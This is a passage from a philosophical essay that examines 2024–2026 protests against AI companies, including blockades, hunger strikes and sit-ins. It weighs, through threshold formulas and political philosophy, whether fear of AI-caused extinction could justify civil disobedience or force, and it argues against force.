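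This was clearly civil disobedience, but it wasn't a response to a disputed threat of extinction. A student who carries a sign accusing OpenAI of buying her senator can look up who funded the senator's campaign, and doesn't need a theory about AI systems that don't exist yet. Her claim about future jobs does involve a forecast, though a much less drastic one than extinction.

The same distinction applies to protests against Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day it went public. In New York, police arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq exchange. The protesters there objected that pension funds would bear the losses if AI shares collapsed, and that Anthropic supplied surveillance and military technology (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). It would therefore be misleading to count those arrests as a sign of how many people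 will break the law to prevent extinction.

Many people who fear extinction protest lawfully. In March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic, then marched to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. According to Futurism, its organiser, Trazzi, called it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Even Stop AI doesn't always block doors. Stop AI (2025) announced only that its members would be in front of OpenAI for two hours in July 2025, under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" That protest may have burdened nobody, but the group's slogan was still far stronger than the evidence supports.

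### The day Anthropic went public

More than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day. Their worries ranged from a financial bubble to AI that its makers can't control, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). The protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

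The rally's organisers wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, or RSI, meaning AI that builds more powerful AI. According to Ban RSI's *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* (2026), companies could keep using today's models for research, but not more powerful ones. Progress would continue at its present pace, and no company would have to pause alone. This is a far smaller demand than the permanent ban Stop AI wants, so weaker evidence could justify it.

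Focal News reports in *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) that dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway around noon, and private security guards failed to persuade them to leave. By half past two the police had handcuffed at least four for blocking the front doors, including Reichstadter. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that a police lieutenant said all four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. It isn't clear what charges they will face, how many people they kept out, or whether the rally's organisers approved of the blockade.

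We can still estimate roughly what the blockade needed to achieve. Suppose it took two and a half hours from each of 200 people, or 500 hours, and had a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a death if the danger was real. If we count a death as 400,000 hours, the threshold formula gives about 0.56 with a weight of 10 on harming innocent people, and 0.11 with a weight of 1.

But a blockade beside a lawful rally should get credit only for what it adds. The rally had its own speakers, giant letters and press cameras. If the sit-in raised the chance of success from 1 in 100 to 1.1 in 100, it added only a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the two thresholds rise to about 0.93 and 0.56. KQED and Mission Local, the site that Pho writes for, did both put the arrests in their headlines, but AFP's *We don't want to die* (2026) led with the protesters' fear instead. So the arrests probably brought some extra local coverage,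 though it isn't clear that they made anyone more worried about AI.

The blockaders made stronger claims than they needed to. One of them, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, told reporters that the situation at Anthropic was "already out of control" and called the office a crime scene. METR's review of the July models gives little support to the first claim. She also said that AI chief executives admit their race threatens human extinction. Anthropic's filing for investors comes fairly close to this, since it reports concerns, some from within the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in these documents partly so that investors can't complain later, and the filing doesn't estimate how likely this one is.

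Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made better use of the same admission. He said governments should stop companies from developing technology that the companies themselves say will greatly endanger everyone. This is awkward for Anthropic even if nobody can settle how dangerous AI is. The admission doesn't show that the danger is real, because a company can be wrong about its own products, but it is a fair reason to ask why the company should decide whether to develop the technology.

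### The five cases side by side

| Protest | Publicity | Persuasion or coercion | Burdens on others | Acceptance of consequences | Evidence of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI at OpenAI, 2024–25 | Open; plan published | Both | Slight on the Saturday; otherwise unclear | Sought arrest and trial; Reichstadter apparently defied a court order and Kirchner missed a hearing | Ellen debated critics, but the 99% claim was weak |
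| Reichstadter's fast, 2025 | Open | Appeal with moral pressure | Slight | Mainly risks to his own health | Gave reasons; checking unclear |
| Students at OpenAI's Washington office, August 2026 | Open | Mostly persuasion | Two hours in a lobby | Risked arrest; outcome unclear | Unclear; the complaints were not about extinction |
| Blockade of Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | Open, beside a rally | Both | Up to two and a half hours at the front doors | Stayed until arrest; cases pending | Cited the industry's own warnings; some claims went further |
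| Callender's fast, from November 2026 | Open; daily updates | Appeal with pressure through bad press | Slight | Mainly risks to his own health | Said what would make him stop |

The last column is the least reliable because it records what people said in public. A protester who spent a month reading the best objections to her view might never mention it to a reporter, and someone who quotes a famous scientist may have read nothing else.

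### Where the theories agree and differ

Every theory discussed so far would accept the lawful rally, and most would judge a short, open sit-in much more leniently than the plan in Stop AI's press release to barricade AI companies until they stop. Lefkowitz's right to disobey excludes coercion, and Dworkin thought pressure was very hard to defend in a dispute about policy. Aitchison allows more coercion when it is used against unchecked power that seriously damages people's lives, but Stop AI would have to establish that AI companies hold such power.

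Rawls, Brownlee and Bryan disagree more about the sit-ins that actually happened. Rawls would probably reject the ones about extinction, because he wanted protesters to appeal to clear injustices. He might be more sympathetic to the students in Washington, since their complaint that companies buy elections is about political equality, which he thought citizens could recognise. Brownlee would probably protect Kaufmyn and Reichstadter even if they are wrong, because both seem consistent, explain themselves and have gone to jail for their cause. Bryan would first ask what each protester had done to find out whether they were wrong.

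Lim's account favours the blockade of Anthropic over the occupation in Washington in one respect. If AI development is unjust, the protesters at Anthropic's front door were interfering with the people who carry it out, while the students in Washington occupied the lobby of a building that OpenAI may share with other tenants. But if it isn't unjust, Anthropic's staff were as innocent as any passer-by.

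Staff at the AI companies are entitled to get to their desks and feel safe there. The companies themselves have weaker grounds for objecting to the protests, because they warned the public that their products could be catastrophic and then kept building them. Critics are right that the protesters have often claimed more than they know. That is a reason to ask the protesters for more honest claims, but it doesn't show that they have nothing to protest about.

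Reichstadter took part in three of these episodes. In less than two years he chained a door on a Saturday, went on hunger strike for a month, returned to OpenAI apparently against a judge's order, and blocked another company's entrance on its busiest day. His belief about AI seems to have stayed much the same. Most people would still judge these acts differently from one another, and they could do so by looking at who bore the burden and whether anyone could make him stop, without deciding how likely he is to be right.

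## If the belief justifies a blockade, does it also justify force?

At OpenAI's door, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" and told the crowd that people have a right to protect their own lives and the people they love, KQED reports. On the day Kaufmyn went to court for her trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a safety nonprofit, said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF. Both men called only for nonviolent action. But both used the language of self-defence, and self-defence against a gunman would normally involve force rather than a sit-in.

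*You can't trust violence*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes people who tell anyone worried about AI that if they really believed it could kill everyone, they would be attacking AI companies. The reasoning seems to be that if a company is endangering everyone, stopping it is defence of others, which permits necessary and proportionate force, and almost any force is proportionate to saving everyone. So Ruth, who blocks the company's door because she thinks the company may kill us all, seems committed to approving of Owen.

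Some people argue that since Owen's plan is plainly wrong, the belief behind it must be false, or Ruth must not really hold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, ridicules the first conclusion in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He points out that a fact is still true even if somebody could use it to argue for violence. He answers the charge of insincerity with the example of people who feared a global nuclear war in 1945. They worked for international controls because they thought controls might prevent the war, and they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

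So the challenge isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but to answer it, Ruth needs a reason for rejecting force that doesn't depend on doubting her own belief. Krueger's image of a gunman makes this look harder than it is, because a gunman knows he is threatening people and disarming him ends the threat. Neither is true of an engineer who thinks her work is safe and whose competitors are doing the same work.

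### Very large stakes

The threshold formula, p\* = wH / (wH + eB), doesn't give Ruth the reason she needs. Suppose the danger is the death of all eight billion people alive, and count each death as 400,000 hours, as before. Then B is 3.2 quadrillion hours. Suppose also that a blockade and an act of force each have a one in a million chance of preventing the disaster, so that eB is 3.2 billion hours. The blockade takes 400 hours from innocent people if the danger is imaginary, and the act of force does harm equal to one death. If w is 10, the thresholds are

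- blockade: 4,000 / (4,000 + 3.2 billion), or about 1 in 800,000;
- force: 4 million / (4 million + 3.2 billion), or about 1 in 800.

Force needs a probability about a thousand times higher than a blockade does, so in a sense the lower-warrant claim is true. But the formula would allow both for someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, because 10% is far above both thresholds. It would allow the blockade and forbid the force only for people who put the probability between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 800, and few of them are likely to be protesting. As B grows without limit, both thresholds fall towards zero.

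If we capped B at a million deaths, the threshold for force would rise to about 0.91, while the blockade's would still be only about 0.01. That is roughly the result most people want, but the cap has no other justification, and it implies that the deaths of the remaining 7,999 million people would make no difference. It seems better to conclude that expected harm alone can't distinguish the two acts, and to look for something else that can.

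### Rights and frightening stories

The engineer has a right not to be injured, and if her work is harmless, she keeps that right however good Owen's evidence was. The formula represents this right only as the weight w, which a large enough B will always outweigh. Perhaps the right should be something stronger than a weight.

An innocent person's right not to be injured probably can't be absolute. Many people who take rights seriously think it would be permissible to injure one innocent person if this were certain to save everyone else. But they can accept that and still deny that multiplying a disputed risk of death by eight billion people would also justify the injury.

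Suppose a man believes his neighbour's radio telescope may attract hostile aliens who will kill everybody. On the figures above, he could use force against her if his evidence made this slightly more likely than 1 in 800. If he feared for a thousand inhabited planets instead of one, he could act on a thousandth of that probability. Her right not to be attacked would then depend on how terrible a disaster the people around her could imagine, so it would protect her from hardly anyone, and least from those with the wildest fears.

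This is a good reason to require that a catastrophe be well established, and not just very large, before it can override someone's right not to be injured, though it leaves open exactly what "well established" means. If nearly every informed person came to agree with Owen about AI, this reply would lose much of its strength, and the case against him would have to rest on the other replies.

The same reasoning protects workers shut out of a blockaded office, though less strongly. People should not lose access to their jobs for months because someone has imagined a disaster, but a credible warning may be enough to justify keeping them out for two hours one morning.

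### An act that could make things worse

Yudkowsky thinks violence against AI developers is useless, however sure someone is of the threat. He compares it to a parent killing puppies because their child has terminal cancer. How sure the parent is of the diagnosis doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He argues that if one researcher or company stopped, others would carry on, so only a ban that holds everywhere could prevent the disaster.

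Other writers worried about AI think violence would be counterproductive. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that it would increase the risk of extinction, partly because it would turn a contest of ideas into a contest of physical force, which safety advocates would quickly lose. *You can't trust violence* adds that it would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Governments might also treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder.

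To include this possibility, let g be the chance that an act brings about a disaster that would otherwise not have happened, supposing the danger is real. The act is then worthwhile only if

**p(e − g)B ≥ (1 − p)wH.**

If g is larger than e, no probability is high enough. A larger B makes the act look worse, because there is more to lose. Suppose the act has a 2 in a million chance of preventing everyone's death and a 3 in a million chance of causing it. If the danger is real, the act loses 8,000 lives on average. With the two chances reversed, it saves 8,000. Nobody can predict the political effects of violence to within one part in a million, so anyone who relies on the size of the stakes doesn't know whether the act would save or lose lives on average.

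Experiments don't settle whether violent protest helps or harms a cause either. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which combined experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protests increased support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent ones reduced it by 0.04 of a standard deviation, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12. Another commenter objects that such experiments miss the effects of intimidation, and that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Research by Erica Chenoweth suggests that nonviolent movements generally do better, but *You can't trust violence* notes that Chenoweth studied campaigns for independence or regime change, which may not tell us much about campaigns for a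 narrower policy.

So we can't say that violence always backfires. But the lack of proof that it does isn't enough to justify Owen's use of force. If the distant effects of his act could be good or bad, he can only be confident that he will injure someone.

Many people find the argument that violence is useless unsatisfying, because someone who rejects violence only for that reason might use it if it worked. Some readers asked Yudkowsky whether he would approve of terrorism if it worked. According to one commenter, he said no and pointed to an earlier essay about why ends don't justify means among humans. That seems the right answer, but it doesn't rely on violence being useless. The argument from uselessness is helpful mainly because it may persuade someone who has stopped listening to the argument from rights.

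It also counts heavily against coercive blockades. Yudkowsky says that driving an AI company out of one city would not protect the families who live there, though some of his readers think he is too dismissive of local efforts. If he is right, closing one company's office for a month won't protect them either, and a blockade meant to stop the work by itself is nearly as futile as Owen's plan. This objection is weaker against a short sit-in to demand a law, since its success doesn't depend on the company staying closed.

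### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to supervise the specialised chips used for advanced AI, and he accepts that states might have to enforce it militarily as a last resort. This invites the objection that he opposes violence only when private individuals commit it.

He answers that lawful force, when it works properly, is predictable and avoidable. A person who pays her taxes knows that nobody will arrest her for not paying them. If a treaty banned some kinds of AI research, an engineer could read the rules and stop doing that research. The engineer can't avoid Owen's force in the same way, because she can't know what he has been reading or what he has decided it entitles him to do.

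Lawmaking also lets other people examine the evidence before anyone uses force. A legislature can hear from sceptics, demand documents that Ruth and Owen will never see, and begin with inspections. These are reasons to prefer law even if Owen understands AI better than most legislators.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters accepts the distinction between predictable and chaotic force but doubts that it matches the distinction between states and everyone else. The commenter argues that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king had broken. States can also be capricious. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help Owen, who isn't enforcing a rule that the engineer could have known and followed.

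Another commenter asks what people should do if the law refuses to act. Force fails the necessity condition as long as they can still persuade voters, bring lawsuits or campaign for a treaty. But that depends on what is possible at the time. If Kaufmyn is right that extinction may come within one to three years, a day could arrive when none of these methods would work soon enough. Anyone who rejected force only because gentler methods remained would then have no reason left to reject it, and frightened people will always be tempted to think that day has come. So this reply is sound for now, but there must be other reasons to reject force.

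The necessity condition applies to blockades as well. Ruth should have a reason to think that standing on the pavement with her placard won't be enough, and a stronger reason if she wants to close the building. She can meet this condition more easily than Owen because a sit-in is one of the gentler methods. As long as people can still hold a sit-in, Owen can't say that he has no alternative.

### When one mistake is enough

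The unilateralist's curse, which one critic raised against blockades at AI companies, is a stronger objection to violence.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the problem arises even when everyone involved wants only what is best for all. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

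People can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken blockade by agreeing to act only if several of them favour it. In the earlier example, twenty people each had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring a blockade. If they went ahead only when at least five of them agreed, the chance of a mistaken blockade would fall from 64% to about 0.3%. This rule helps much less if they have all read the same misleading article.

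Anyone who is the only one of his friends prepared to use force should therefore treat this as evidence that he has misjudged, even if he doesn't think they are cleverer than he is. Stop AI's members seem to have taken a similar view when they feared that Kirchner might become violent and warned the companies.

The unilateralist's curse affects blockades less than force. One person can injure someone before anybody else has a chance to object, but closing every entrance to a large office for a month takes far more people, and whoever proposes it has to convince them. If they all turn out to be wrong, the police can still end the blockade.

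A rule of always deferring to the group would also have drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. A lone dissenter is sometimes right, and a society that required everyone to get permission would lose some valuable warnings. But this is a much better argument for letting people speak than for letting them injure one another, because everyone else can ignore a foolish warning.

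Ruth could also apply the argument to the AI companies. If ten of them judge separately whether a new kind of system is safe to build, and any one can go ahead, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. This serious complaint supports giving the decision to a body that answers to the public, but not to Owen, who would be one more person acting alone.

### A rule for every feared catastrophe

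Owen isn't the only person who believes that others are causing deaths on a vast scale. *You can't trust violence* mentions people who bombed abortion clinics and said they were preventing the murder of unborn children. Ruth's former cellmate fears that limits on AI will lead to millions of deaths. If a sincere belief in catastrophe permitted force, the cellmate would be permitted to use it against Ruth.

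Suppose ten groups each fear a different catastrophe, and one of them is right. A rule that permits force on sincere belief would allow ten campaigns of violence. Nine would target people who threaten nobody, and the tenth may not prevent its catastrophe. Everyone, including the group that is right, has good reason to prefer a rule that limits all ten to persuasion and law.

Owen might propose a narrower rule that permits force only when the belief is true. But each group would apply this rule to itself, and each thinks its belief is true. *You can't trust violence* says it is "simply a fact" that AI poses unacceptable risks to everyone. A commenter replies that followers of dangerous ideologies also consider their core beliefs facts. This warning may seem unfair, since the piece argues against violence, but a rule that relies on people to tell facts from their own convictions wouldn't restrain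 those who most need restraining.

Ordinary self-defence also relies on private judgment, but that judgment is usually based on the kind of public signal Bolinger requires. Opposing groups can therefore follow the same rule without constantly using it against each other.

Hardly anyone would let every group with a sincere fear close a workplace until it got what it wanted, but a society could probably tolerate each group blocking one door for a morning. The argument from rules therefore excludes Owen's plan and the month-long blockade but allows Ruth's sit-in.

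### Philosophers who doubt the line

Some philosophers think the usual line around civil disobedience is in the wrong place or matters less than people suppose. Their arguments might seem to help Owen.

Lai (2019), in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, argues that the usual reasoning for civil disobedience sometimes also justifies secret leaks, sabotage or even violence. On the common view, disobedience in a reasonably just society can be justified only if it is civil. People who hold this view usually say that we should obey the law because obedience serves some value, such as justice, rescuing others from danger, or fair democratic decisions. They conclude that civil disobedience is justified when obedience fails to serve that value and civil disobedience would serve it better. Lai replies that uncivil acts would sometimes serve it best.

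Like Raz, he denies that the act with the worse reputation always does more harm. A leak, for example, may only embarrass a government.

But Lai doesn't lower the standard of evidence. He requires the act to be necessary and its burdens proportionate, and, as in his later work with Lim, he allows heavier burdens on people responsible for the wrong, especially if they act freely and knowingly. An engineer who sincerely believes her work is safe doesn't clearly fit that description. His examples mostly involve harms people can observe, such as police violence, and he defends environmental sabotage on the condition that it "will genuinely save people's lives". Informed people dispute whether stopping the engineer would save anyone. Lai accepts that sincere disobedients can misjudge necessity or proportionality. He considers their acts unjustified when they do, but thinks society should treat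 them differently from ordinary criminals.

Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). According to *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (Bertram, 2018), she shows that the main arguments for obeying the law can require people in an unjust society to resist it, sometimes uncivilly. These arguments appeal to justice, fairness, the duty to rescue people in danger, and the obligations and dignity of members of a community. For example, if the law forbids people to help migrants who are in danger of dying in the Arizona desert, the duty to rescue requires them to break it.

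Owen might say that he has a duty to rescue everyone. But a migrant dying of thirst is in danger whatever anyone believes about the future, and a bottle of water will help. Bertram reports that Delmas accepts force in self-defence and in defence of others in grave danger, but thinks punching a Nazi who is merely talking to a camera would normally go too far. One of Bertram's readers asks whether the duty Delmas describes falls on everyone who thinks their own idea of justice is correct, which is the problem of the ten groups again. Her clearest cases avoid this problem because others can see the victims and their injuries.

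In *Uncivil Disobedience*, Adams argues that civil disobedience can coerce people, infringe some of their rights and even include violence against property, but never violence against other people. Adams thinks a commitment to the shared project of living together is what makes disobedience civil, and a person who attacks his opponents treats violence as an acceptable way to settle disagreements with them.

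This helps to explain why many people feel that Ruth and Owen are doing different kinds of thing. Ruth expects to go on living with the engineers and may one day have to admit to them that she was wrong, while Owen treats them as obstacles. But Adams is defining civil disobedience, not saying which acts are justified. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of kidnapping an official who administers an unjust policy. Adams accepts that such an act can be morally justifiable but denies that it is civil disobedience. A month-long blockade, on the other hand, might count as civil disobedience for Adams and still be wrong. So we can't use his definition to decide how much evidence either act requires.

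Jason Brennan challenges a different distinction, the one between a democratic government's agents and civilians. In *When May We Kill Government Agents?*, he argues that people may defend themselves and others against either under the same conditions. On his view, if a bystander may stop a masked man shooting at children in a park, she may also stop a police officer who starts shooting at an unarmed woman and her children in a minivan.

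Brennan takes his conditions from the common law. Like California's rule, they include imminent danger and a reasonable belief that deadly force is necessary. He adds that a belief can be reasonable even if a reasonable person could doubt it. Taken alone, this quite lenient standard might allow a disputed belief about AI to justify force, but the requirements of imminence and necessity prevent that. Brennan also says he is discussing only immediate threats, and sets aside violence meant to overturn laws or produce social change.

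In any case, Brennan's argument doesn't help Owen, because the engineer isn't an official. He rejects only the special protection claimed for officials, so the engineer still has the protection that every civilian has.

Brennan wants observers to be more cautious about using force against officials. Sepe, in *When All Else Fails*, a review of Brennan's 2018 book of the same name, reports that Brennan tells observers to start by assuming that a police officer who acts violently has a good reason. Sepe thinks this doesn't go far enough. Suppose an officer is using force on a man, and a passer-by who thinks the force is unjust attacks the officer. A second passer-by thinks the first is the criminal and attacks her. Both passers-by may be sincere and have reasonable grounds for their beliefs. They can at least see the same few seconds of violence, whereas people who disagree about what AI will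 do in three years have no such shared event to observe.
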